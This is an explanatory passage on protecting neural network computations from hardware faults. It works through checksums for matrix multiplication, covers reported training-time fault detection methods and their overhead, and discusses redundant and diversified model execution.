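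A checksum can detect errors that occur during a calculation. Suppose a layer multiplies the inputs 5 and 6 by two rows of weights, (2, 3) and (1, 4). The results are 28 and 29. The program also multiplies the inputs by the sums of the columns, (3, 7), and gets 57, which equals 28 + 29. If a flipped bit turns 28 into 92, the totals no longer match. This works because multiplying by the weights is a linear operation. It doesn't work across a ReLU, which isn't linear. For example, ReLU(3) + ReLU(−5) is 3, but ReLU(3 − 5) is 0.

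Altenbernd and colleagues report that Ma's team tried checksums for matrix multiplication on real faulty machines, mostly without success, probably because the faults lay outside the multiplication circuits. During training, Altenbernd's team instead looks for suspicious weight updates and repeats the last step when it finds one. This helps if the fault is no longer present on the second attempt. Xia and colleagues repeat only the calculation of queries and keys, monitor the rest and rescale the gradients, which adds 1.65 to 6.76% to the running time.

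Running the whole network on separate machines covers faults in any part of the calculation, but it takes roughly two or three times the hardware. Comparisons of the machines' outputs must also allow for rounding differences, unless the network uses fixed-point arithmetic. Identical copies share any errors in the learned function, so protecting against those as well requires diversified models, like the camera and radar estimates in the cruise control example.
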